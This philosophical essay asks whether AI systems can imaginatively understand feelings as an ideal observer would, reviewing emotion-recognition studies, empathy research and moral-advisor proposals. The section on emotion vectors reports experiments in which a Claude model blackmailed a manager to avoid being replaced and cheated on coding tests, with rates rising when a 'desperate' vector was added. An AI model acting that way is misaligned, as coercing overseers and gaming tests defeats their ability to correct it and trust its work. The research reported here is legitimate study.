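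Only two of the five tests are about recognising what someone feels. The other three are about what to do, such as how to treat a colleague who has just lost his job and is crying. The models averaged 78 and 85 per cent on the two recognition tests, and people averaged 60 and 67. The models' lead of 18 points on each is large, but smaller than their lead of 26 to 30 points on the other three.

The models' training data may have included some of the questions, since several of the tests are available online. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models also scored 86 per cent on a test whose questions are under copyright, compared with 56 per cent for people. ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of the tests, which 467 people found about as difficult overall as the originals.

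A more serious limitation is how the test-makers decided which answers were right. Alfonso is fictional, so they couldn't ask him what he felt, and they used a theory about which situations produce which emotions. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned what people generally feel and when, much as people born blind learn what colours are for, but it doesn't show that the model can tell what any actual person feels.

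The stories also tend to state plainly what happened. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and included questions about feelings that people were hiding. In English, GPT-5 scored highest at naming openly shown emotions, with 60 per cent, but scored only 32 per cent for hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for hidden emotions, with 38 per cent.

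In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the junior's emotion as grievance, but the expected answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Many people might choose grievance too. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent on hidden emotions when the questions were in Chinese. People presumably hide their feelings just as well in Chinese as in other languages, so some of the difficulty may lie in how the questions are worded.

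### Predicting what a particular person feels

A better test compares a model's answer with what the person reports feeling. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label their own posts, 729 in total, with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Five models then labelled the same posts, as did other people, some of whom shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author.

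The models did better than either group, mainly because they missed fewer emotions. They found half of the emotions the authors had reported, while people who resembled the authors found 29 per cent. But when the models named an emotion, they were right only about 38 per cent of the time, the same as those people. For grief and sadness, people who resembled the authors did as well as the models or better.

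The researchers asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, and these may not be all the emotions they felt. A man who posts a cheerful beach photo in the week of his divorce might tick only "joy". *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of people who had rated, just after speaking, how pleasant their feelings were and how calm or agitated they were. Given transcripts, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted pleasantness modestly well and agitation hardly at all.

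Neither the model nor human observers could detect bodily agitation in these recordings, and their judgements of pleasantness matched the speakers' ratings about equally well. The model may therefore have missed agitation because it is hard to detect from outside, rather than because the model has no body.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including several from 2026. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots and marked changes in their mood as they went, choosing from twenty emotion words. The models then read the conversations and tried to predict which words the people had chosen. The table compares the three studies. A perfect score is 1 in every row, but the studies used different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

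| Study | Models | What they had to match | Models' score | Human observers' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Emotions the author chose for a post | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-oss-20B | How pleasant the speaker felt | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-oss-20B | How agitated the speaker felt | 0.04 | −0.18 |
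| Lubrano and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight others | Emotion words the user chose while chatting | 0.11 to 0.14 | – |

The scores in the last row are very low, but the task was hard. A model got no credit for "nervous" if the person had chosen "jittery". With partial credit for similar words, the best score was 0.28, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an "Omniscient" mode, the researchers also told the models each person's mood before the conversation and the results of their personality and mental health questionnaires. This is less than Firth's ideal observer would know, and it didn't improve the overall score for most models.

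All eleven models were worse at tracking the feelings of participants with a mental health diagnosis. Only five participants had one, so this may reflect those five people more than their diagnoses. If the gap holds up in larger groups, a model used as an impartial judge would misread people with a diagnosis more often than others.

How well a model reads feelings can also depend heavily on the topic. In El-Tawil and colleagues' recordings, gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 for pleasantness when speakers discussed something very important to them, and close to zero when the subject hardly mattered to them. The same model had rated how important each passage was, so its ratings may partly reflect which passages it could read most easily. But the result is plausible, since people usually give more clues to their feelings when describing their mother's illness than when describing a bus timetable.

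### Writing replies that people find empathic

Readers often find a model's replies more empathic than a person's. In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues published four experiments in which 556 people read accounts of personal experiences and compared replies to them. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those from selected human writers, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) describes two studies by Lee and colleagues with a similar result for peer-support messages.

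Other experiments show that people rate a reply lower if they think it comes from AI. Also in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. Language models generated the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive.

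The two sets of results are compatible, because a well-worded reply can lose some credit for coming from a machine and still be rated above a clumsy human one. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarizes the research as showing that models' replies are often rated higher than people's when readers don't know the source, but that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from AI.

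Neither kind of experiment measures how well a model understands anyone. In Rubin's studies, changing a reply's label couldn't change how well the reply fitted the participant's situation, so the ratings must partly reflect what participants believed about the reply's source. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, perhaps because participants reasonably thought a program couldn't mean such things.

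Readers who don't know the source of a reply are judging its wording, which is a poor guide to what the writer feels or understands. A sympathy card can comfort a widow its author never met. Conversely, the 968 participants in a study by Kumar and colleagues said they felt empathy but regularly failed to express it when offering support to a language model that played someone with troubles at home or at work. They improved after another model coached them. Before the coaching, readers might well have preferred a chatbot's replies to theirs.

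The readers in such experiments are also often not the people who needed comforting. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outsiders' ratings with those of the people who had sought support, on questions such as whether the support seekers felt understood. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the support seekers was 0.33 for online workers and only 0.11 for trained experts.

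The models that are best at naming emotions don't always rank highest for their replies. In Lv and colleagues' tests in English, GPT-5 answered 54 per cent of the objective questions correctly and Kimi K2 answered 47 per cent. In pairwise comparisons of the models' English conversations, however, Kimi K2 ranked first of nine and GPT-5 ranked eighth.

In one of their Chinese scenarios, a woman has made a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, picked up on that comparison, which she had mentioned without saying that it hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave her a structured list of options for talking to him. GPT-5 may have identified the hurt and still produced the wrong sort of reply.

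### What text leaves out

Models learn about feelings mostly from text, which may convey some parts of an experience better than others. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word names is, how much we experience it through senses such as smell or touch, and which parts of the body we use with it.

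The models' ratings were most like people's for features that don't depend on the senses or the body, less so for sensory features, and least so for bodily movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features, which suggests that the differences were at least partly due to missing sensory information.

Going by this study, a model might learn from text that grief is very unpleasant, follows a death and eases with time. It would probably do worse on sensations such as heavy limbs or a tight throat, though people write about those too. This is only a guess, because the study concerned words rather than people's feelings at a particular moment.

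### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A predictive model of feelings correctly identifies what people feel, by whatever means. A functional model also has internal states that play the causal role of a feeling, whether or not it feels anything. Fear, for example, makes people notice threats and try to escape, so a functional model of fear would need a state with similar effects.

Questionnaires are unlikely to reveal whether a language model has emotional states. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that language models did well on standard tests of cognitive empathy but scored below people on affective empathy. But tests of affective empathy usually rely on self-reported feelings, and a model trained on human writing could produce such reports whether or not they were true.

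In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead looked inside one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found its representation of desperation, for example, in four steps.

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about desperate characters, and the same number for each of 170 other emotions.
2. They ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers.
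3. They averaged the activity over the desperation stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is a list of numbers called a vector, which marks how desperation differs from the other emotions.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active. The user isn't terrified, so the vector can't be tracking the user's feeling. Its response is more like the anguish Smith's onlooker feels at seeing a person who has lost their reason.

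The researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour by steering it, which means adding a small multiple of a vector to the model's activity or subtracting one. In one test, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the scenario showed that the company was about to replace the assistant and that the manager responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent. Subtracting it reduced the rate to zero, as did adding the "calm" vector. Subtracting the "calm" vector raised the rate to 66 per cent.

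They found a similar pattern when the model had to write code for a set of tests it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent with it strongly increased. In one example, increasing the vector led the model to cheat, but nothing in its writing sounded desperate.

Emotional language is an unreliable guide to what is happening inside a model. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared how models write when they repeatedly fail at a task. Google's Gemma often wrote about "struggling" or taking a deep breath, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used little emotional language beyond an occasional "ugh", and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed almost entirely technical. These differences might come only from how each company trained its model to write.

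Sofroniew and colleagues call the states they found "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply that the model feels anything. They also describe several differences from human emotions. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model may look up earlier emotions when it needs them, so it could behave consistently without staying in one state. It also uses the same vectors for the user, characters in stories and the assistant it plays.

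*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses this last point to argue for caution. A model may represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, just as a novelist does. Steering the model by altering that representation doesn't settle whether the fear is the model's own, because altering a representation that helps predict text will change the text either way. Better evidence would be a state that follows the system's own history and circumstances and isn't fully explained by the human emotion concepts it learned from text.

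One of Anthropic's examples comes close to this. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model generated a comment about how much of its limited text allowance it had used with work still to do. The comment concerned the model's own situation, but a story about a programmer running out of time might activate the same vector, so the example doesn't meet the second half of the requirement.

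It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other systems. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports steering emotions in small open models, though steering Qwen, a Chinese model, also made Chinese words appear in its output. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes that most of this research has looked inside one model at a time, using only text.

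### Modelling others by reusing oneself

Hume's Anna understands Ben's fear by drawing on fear she has felt herself. Claude seems to have acquired its emotion concepts in the opposite order. Its representations of emotions probably come mostly from learning to predict what people and fictional characters would write, and its developers only later trained it to play a character of its own. Some researchers have tried to build systems that follow Anna's order.

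Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan's *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes a system that uses its own way of making decisions to identify and imitate another agent. The idea comes from simulation accounts of how people understand one another. The system works in a very simple world, a grid of 15 by 15 squares.

The researchers trained one agent to collect food in the grid. It learned how to represent the grid, what its moves would do and which situations were worth reaching. The researchers trained a second agent to go to the lower left edge instead, and they added a decoy that wandered at random. A new system started with a copy of everything the food collector had learned and watched the second agent move. The new system could see only positions.

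The system tried to predict what would happen next by assuming that something like itself was choosing the moves. It could change what it had copied to improve its predictions, but it was penalized for large changes. The decoy's random movements didn't fit the assumption well. After 35 rounds, when the system had to play the second agent's game itself, it did far better than chance and almost as well as that agent.

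To succeed, the system had to keep the food collector's knowledge of how moves work but change what it treated as worth reaching. Hare's trumpet player has to do the same to understand his neighbour. If the penalty for change were too high, the system would presumably treat every agent as if it wanted food.

This is a long way from modelling feelings. The system inferred what another agent would do in a tiny world that it could see completely. The researchers also chose a starting agent built like its target. They hope a later version will combine the other agent's aims with its own, which they say would give it a tendency to care for others. Whether it did would depend on how it combined them, since an agent can also use its knowledge of what another wants to cause harm, as a torturer does.

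Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried a more direct method in 2024. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to process sentences about itself and similar sentences about other people more similarly. They tested it with a story in which a burglar asks which room contains the valuable object. The share of deceptive answers fell from 74 to 17 per cent. However, most people would lie to a burglar, so this is an odd test of whether a system treats others well.

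Kuhn and colleagues object that the method relies mainly on intuition and on correctly finding the model's representations of itself and others. Too much overlap would also be undesirable, because complete overlap would turn affective empathy into emotional contagion. An observer that represented itself and everyone else in exactly the same way could imagine hunger without being able to tell who was hungry.

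## Does simulated understanding satisfy the imaginative requirement?

Suppose a small charity can pay for one more person's treatment. Owen is a roofer whose back has hurt every day for six years. Leila's husband died in March, and she has hardly left the house since. The money would send Owen to a pain clinic or Leila to a bereavement counsellor, and the trustees want to help whoever needs it more. An ideal observer would vividly imagine how Owen's back feels by four in the afternoon, and how Leila feels when she wakes up and remembers that her husband is dead. Several philosophers and computer scientists have suggested that people could get help with moral decisions from software that may feel nothing.

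### An advisor without emotions

The proposal closest to Firth's theory is the artificial moral advisor, which Giubilini and Savulescu described in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). This program would take a user's moral principles, collect the relevant facts and recommend what to do. Someone who cared about farm animals could ask it to choose a restaurant, and a health official could ask it about quarantining a town. Experts would build in some limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing.

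Like Firth's observer, the advisor would be disinterested, consistent and dispassionate. Giubilini and Savulescu take "dispassionate" in the broad sense, so even love and compassion wouldn't affect it. But they drop the requirement that it know and imagine everything. A working program has to select facts, and this one would select them by the user's standards.

That change could matter a lot to Leila. Suppose a trustee thinks charity should go to the sick and doesn't count grief as a sickness. The advisor would look up Owen's scans but not check how Leila was sleeping. The trustee's failure of imagination would then determine which facts the advisor collected, and Firth's observer was meant to be free of such failures.

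Giubilini and Savulescu do suggest that the advisor could use personal stories or games to encourage users to empathise. A trustee who read Leila's diary might change her mind about grief. This could work even if the program understood nothing, because, as Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines*, taking someone's word for something is different from being prompted by them to see it for yourself. In one of their examples, a biologist has a colleague who always jokes that she got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a program might pick out the diary entry that made the trustee imagine Leila's mornings, without imagining them itself. But then the trustee, not the program, would meet the imaginative requirement.

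### Replacing what emotions do

Giubilini and Savulescu respond to the objection that morality needs emotions by arguing that emotions matter for the functions they serve, and that software could serve some of those functions better. Emotions are quick substitutes for calculations we have no time to do. They also draw our attention to things that may matter morally, though not very reliably. Disgust, for example, may alert someone to a real problem, but it also leads some people to condemn gay sex. Software could do the calculations properly and point out whatever was relevant by the user's own standards.

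Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this is incomplete. If Hume is right that approval is a feeling, the advisor can't approve of anything on the user's behalf. Emotions also get people to act on their judgements. They suggest two kinds of technology that might help. One would warn people when their bodies were in a state likely to distort their decisions, such as the low blood sugar that one study linked to aggression in married couples. The other is neurofeedback, which shows people their brain activity so that they can learn to change it, including in areas related to empathy. They admit that this research is at an early stage.

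The concession about approval is significant for an ideal observer theory because the theory depends on how the observer reacts. In this arrangement the user reacts, so the advisor is more like the observer's research assistant than the observer itself.

Giubilini and Savulescu also leave out that we seem to learn from feelings how bad things are. The doctor who got a kidney stone learned from it how bad her patients' pain had been. If we do learn this from feelings, faster calculation can't replace them, because the calculation can't start without that information.

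### Adding up pain and grief

Computer scientists noticed this problem early. James Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot*, presented in 1991, considers how a robot might choose the act with the best consequences. The robot would give each person's happiness a number, multiply it by how much that person counts, and add up the results. An egoist counts only himself, while a utilitarian counts everyone equally. Gips thought a robot might be able to follow such a rule all day, which hardly any human does. But he saw a "tremendous problem of measurement", because it is hard to predict people's happiness in a form that anyone can add up or even compare.

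In 2007, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described a version in which the machine multiplies the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by how long it will last and how likely it is. Suppose either treatment, if it works, will improve the patient's life by one point on this scale.

| | Improvement | Days | Chance of success | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
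| Owen | 1 | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Leila | 1 | 200 | 80% | 160 |

Leila gets the money. But if relieving a point of Owen's pain is worth a tenth more than relieving a point of Leila's grief, his total rises to 165 and he gets it instead. Asking them won't settle the matter, since both may rate their suffering eight out of ten and mean different things by it.

Vivid imagination would probably help a judge most here. An observer that could imagine Owen's pain and Leila's grief might compare them directly. Unlike Ruth's and Clara's lives, the pain and the grief don't seem to exclude each other, since many widows also have back pain.

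The Andersons accepted that people need empathy to be sensitive to suffering, and that empathy depends on having had similar emotions. But they thought engineers might be able to train a machine to take suffering into account without any emotions. They added that emotions often carry people away and stop them from doing the right thing. This may well be true, but someone would still have to give the machine figures for how much people suffer.

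### A machine as Smith's spectator

Smith's impartial spectator seems an even less promising role for a machine, because the spectator judges by comparing feelings. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, nevertheless suggests that people could consult an AI alongside the spectator they imagine. Our imagined spectators tend to share the prejudices of the society we grew up in. A model trained on accounts of a much wider range of lives might reveal what we miss, though Tomczak warns that it could also learn and reinforce our prejudices.

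He admits that following moral rules isn't enough for a spectator, which must also understand emotions, "without which there cannot be true sympathy". He says a machine could add a dispassionate extra layer of assessment. That could be useful as a second opinion, but it isn't the sympathy Smith had in mind.

Smith's remarks about bodily pain suggest how such a machine might go wrong. He thought that onlookers sympathise poorly with pain, which they can hardly imagine, and much more readily with loss. In his view, losing a leg is a worse calamity than losing a mistress, but a tragedy about a lost leg would be ridiculous. If he was right, people have probably written more, and more movingly, about widows than about people with back pain. A model that learned from their writing might favour Leila for reasons unrelated to how much she was suffering.

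In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection to Giubilini and Savulescu. They argue that people have no fixed set of values to enter into such a program. We hold many competing values, and which one wins depends on the situation and our recent experiences. Someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may care more about racial justice afterwards. Liu and colleagues think that this flexibility is often useful, and that people are never free enough of bias to enter their "true" values.

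This damages the device more than it damages Firth's theory, since Firth stipulates that the observer is consistent. Suppose a trustee sets up the advisor in January, loses her father in February, and then gives grief much more weight. Her loss may have biased her, or it may have taught her how bad grief is. The advisor can't tell which, because it takes its standards from her. An observer able to imagine grief accurately could check.

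### Predicting, modelling and re-creating

A machine could simulate Owen's pain with a predictive model, which only has to predict his feelings correctly, or with a functional model, whose internal states do what pain does in him. It could also re-create the pain by having the same kind of experience itself.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a model that predicts the judge's verdict, not the patient's feelings. In its example, a hospital wakes a surgeon at three in the morning to decide which patient gets a kidney.

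1. Researchers ask people which facts about patients should and shouldn't affect the decision.
2. They make up pairs of patients for whom these considerations conflict, and ask people to choose one or flip a coin.
3. They train a model to predict the choices.
4. They estimate how people would choose if they were better informed, less confused and less biased. For example, they can give some participants more information and see whether their choices change.

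The surgeon could then compare her decision with the one she would make under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an ideal observer's judgement as evidence of what is right, not as what makes it right, so they need only predict that judgement accurately.

The researchers mention the objection that an AI can't know what it is like to be a kidney patient fighting to stay alive. They answer that human concerns can be built into the system, which could work if the people surveyed had imagined the patients' lives. But a participant can be informed, clear-headed and fair without imagining those lives, like the judge who knew the famine only as a set of facts. The researchers could try to correct for this too, perhaps by having some participants spend a week with Owen and Leila before choosing. The model would then predict the verdict of people who had imagined both lives. That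 may be all the trustees need, but the model would make this prediction without imagining either life, just as we can predict a bat's reactions without taking up its perspective.

Whether a functional model does better depends on what makes imagining vivid. Firth wanted the observer to imagine facts vividly because facts that people merely know can fail to move them. So one could say that an observer imagines Owen's pain vividly if its representation of the pain affects its reaction as much as perceiving the pain would. A functional model could meet that standard. The emotion vectors in Claude that change how often it cheats are a small example of representations with such effects. But changing a model's behavior is far from properly weighing one person's pain against another's grief.

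On the echo view, however, vividly imagining pain has to be at least slightly painful. A functional model would qualify only if having a state that plays the role of pain is enough to feel pain. Functionalists think it is, but many other philosophers disagree. A re-creation would qualify whether or not functionalists are right.

| What vivid imagining requires | Predictive model | Functional model | Re-creation |
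| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using all the relevant facts at once | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Being affected as if one perceived the facts | Not necessarily | Yes, if it plays the whole role | Yes, if the feeling has its usual effects |
| Feeling something like what the other person feels | No | Only if playing the role is enough | Yes |

Giubilini and Savulescu explain omnipercipience as the ability to visualise, imagine and use all the information simultaneously. Their advisor could use a lot of information without visualising or imagining any of it, so it would meet only the weakest of these standards.

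### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a being without feelings can't understand moral reasons at all. She imagines creatures who feel nothing but behave exactly as we do, including giving to charity and protecting the vulnerable. Suppose a woman asks one of them to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks real algorithms are even further from responding to moral reasons. A robot that offers to carry somebody's shopping is following an instruction and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

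When we think about doing something that would hurt someone, we may flinch as we remember being hurt. Véliz thinks this kind of imagining guides and motivates us. To a machine that felt nothing, values would be only "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each.

She doesn't require a judge to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour. An observer that had felt toothache and loneliness might therefore understand Owen and Leila well enough. This standard is much easier to meet than Firth's, but Nora would still fail it before her operation.

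A functionalist would object that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Véliz replies that programs only follow rough substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a program that avoided making people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and if its designers added an exception for vaccines, it would go wrong somewhere else. This criticism is fair for simple rules, but today's language models learn from a huge number of examples and are unlikely to make that particular mistake. The criticism also doesn't apply to a moral zombie, which by definition does whatever we would do.

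She also replies that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them avoid blame. This is a good reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but it has little bearing on an ideal observer. The observer only has to react, and the trustees remain responsible for what they do with the money.

Only one part of her case applies, the claim that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. This is close to saying that Nora is missing something, which most people accept. It doesn't follow that Nora can't respond to reasons. If she wanted people not to suffer, and stepped off the woman's foot because she knew the woman was suffering, it would be odd to say that she had merely followed an instruction.

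### Is unfeeling empathy good enough?

Similar arguments come up in the debate about whether AI can comfort people. Carlos Montemayor and colleagues argued in 2022 that AI faces obstacles in principle to replacing human empathy in health care. The psychologist Anat Perry made a similar argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) replies to two of her reasons. One is that people who know an AI wrote a message can't sense that anyone is sharing their pain. The other is that human empathy takes time and effort, so receiving it shows us that we matter to someone. Perry later helped lead Rubin's nine studies of how people rate replies they think a person wrote, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025).

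Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what its recipient believes. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. Beliefs about AI can also change. In a 2023 experiment, participants led to think that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic than did those told it was manipulative or had no motives. But the result shows only that people can come to see an AI as empathetic, perhaps mistakenly.

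They also suggest that people would find artificial empathy more genuine if an algorithm treated its own user as more important than anyone else. Leila might like that in a companion, but it would disqualify an ideal observer, which has to be as concerned about Owen as about her. Perry's point about effort doesn't apply to the observer either. We may value a friend's sympathy more because she can't give it to everyone, but having limited sympathy would make someone a worse judge.

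Whether anyone really shares the pain is more relevant. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) argues that an AI may become very good at recognising emotions, but that any reply worded as if it shared them would be untruthful. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) answers that this sets a higher standard than health care normally does, where empathy usually means understanding what a patient feels and conveying that understanding. An AI could plausibly do that. This standard seems reasonable for a nurse with thirty patients, but Firth's is much higher, so an AI could be empathetic enough for a hospital and still not be omnipercipient.

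Other critics think that machines lack vulnerability. *Why care resists coding* (2026) describes care as something that people with bodies and feelings do, knowing that they could need it themselves. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that machines with only cognitive empathy would tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that they should be made vulnerable to harm so they could develop fuller empathy. A machine that could be damaged might have something like a reason to understand damage. But vulnerability alone doesn't make anything feel. Spilled coffee can damage a laptop, for example, but the laptop doesn't feel it. An observer that had to protect itself might also be less disinterested.

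### Does sympathy have to be about feelings?

All these critics assume that a judge who doesn't know how suffering feels is missing something important. Carruthers gives a reason to doubt this in *Sympathy and subjectivity*. He argues that the most basic way things can go badly for someone is that they want something and believe they don't have it, and that how this feels is secondary.

Carruthers starts his argument with pain. Some masochists may welcome certain pains for their own sake. People who have taken some types of morphine say that their pain feels just as it did before but no longer bothers them. In both cases the sensation is present but seems harmless, so Carruthers concludes that the harm of pain lies in having a sensation one doesn't want. One could reply that being bothered by pain is itself a feeling, and that morphine removes that feeling.

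Carruthers then imagines a man called Phenumb, who sees, hears and feels pain as we do, but gets no warm glow when he succeeds and no pang when he fails. Suppose Phenumb works for ten years on a novel that nobody will publish. He feels no disappointment, but he believes that something he valued hasn't come about. Carruthers thinks it makes sense to sympathise with him and to help him if he asks, and this seems right.

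We can't imagine Phenumb's frustration from the inside, because there is no feeling to imagine. Carruthers thinks this shows only a limit of imagination, though it tempts us to conclude that there is nothing to sympathise with. In his view, we can sympathise with people just by understanding their situation, without imagining being them. If so, an observer that had never felt anything could learn what Owen and Leila wanted, and how badly, and wouldn't need to know how they felt. Campbell, who thinks the observer doesn't need omnipercipience, could welcome this argument.

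But the observer would still have to compare their desires. Carruthers suggests that we can measure a desire's strength by whether someone would satisfy it before other desires, or by what they would give up for it. This works fairly well for one person's desires but is less helpful for comparing two people's, since Owen might offer his house to be rid of the pain while Leila, who rents, has no house to offer.

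Grief also raises a difficulty about desire. Leila may be so low that she no longer wants to eat, see her friends or get better. She has fewer desires to frustrate than she had in February, but she is clearly not better off. Carruthers could say that she wants her husband back more than most people ever want anything. He could also say that she wants to stop feeling as she does, since he accepts that unpleasant feelings are usually unwanted and add to a person's frustration. But then part of what she wants is for a feeling to end, and the unfeeling observer would know how much she wanted that without knowing what the feeling was like. This might be enough to decide who gets the treatment, but not to imagine her grief vividly.

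### When the simulation itself feels

An engineer who wanted the machine to meet the strictest standard could keep adding detail to its simulation of Owen. The simulation could include every nerve in his back, his memory of each bad winter, and the way he plans his day around the stairs. At some point it might reproduce everything about his pain that matters, but then the simulation itself might be in pain.

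This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes that an exact simulation would allow complete understanding without feeling. If nothing in the simulation feels pain, it lacks what the strictest reading of the imaginative requirement demands. If something in it does feel pain, the understanding involves feeling after all. The conclusion follows quickly because the strictest reading already demands a feeling, so it won't trouble someone who thinks that a functional model is vivid enough. But on the strictest reading, adding detail to a simulation doesn't remove the need for feeling.

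Philosophers disagree about which half of the dilemma a real machine would face. A functionalist would expect the simulation to feel pain once it was organised the right way. John Searle thought running a program could never be enough, and pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet. Véliz suggests that perhaps only beings with biological bodies can feel, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of how we experience emotions.

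If the observer were separate from the simulation, it could study a simulated Owen in pain without feeling anything itself. But if it can't imagine the first Owen's pain, having a second Owen inside the same computer doesn't obviously help, just as Nora wouldn't understand grief better merely by living with a widower. The observer could learn what the pain was like by sharing it, but then it would be feeling pain.

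Firth didn't have to worry about the harm re-creation might do, because his observer is hypothetical. A real machine that re-created Owen's last six years might cause another six years of pain to decide who should get one course of treatment. Its builders might not know if it had, since a simulation that felt pain and one that only behaved as if it did could produce the same answer. If they weren't sure, they would have a good reason to keep the simulation crude.
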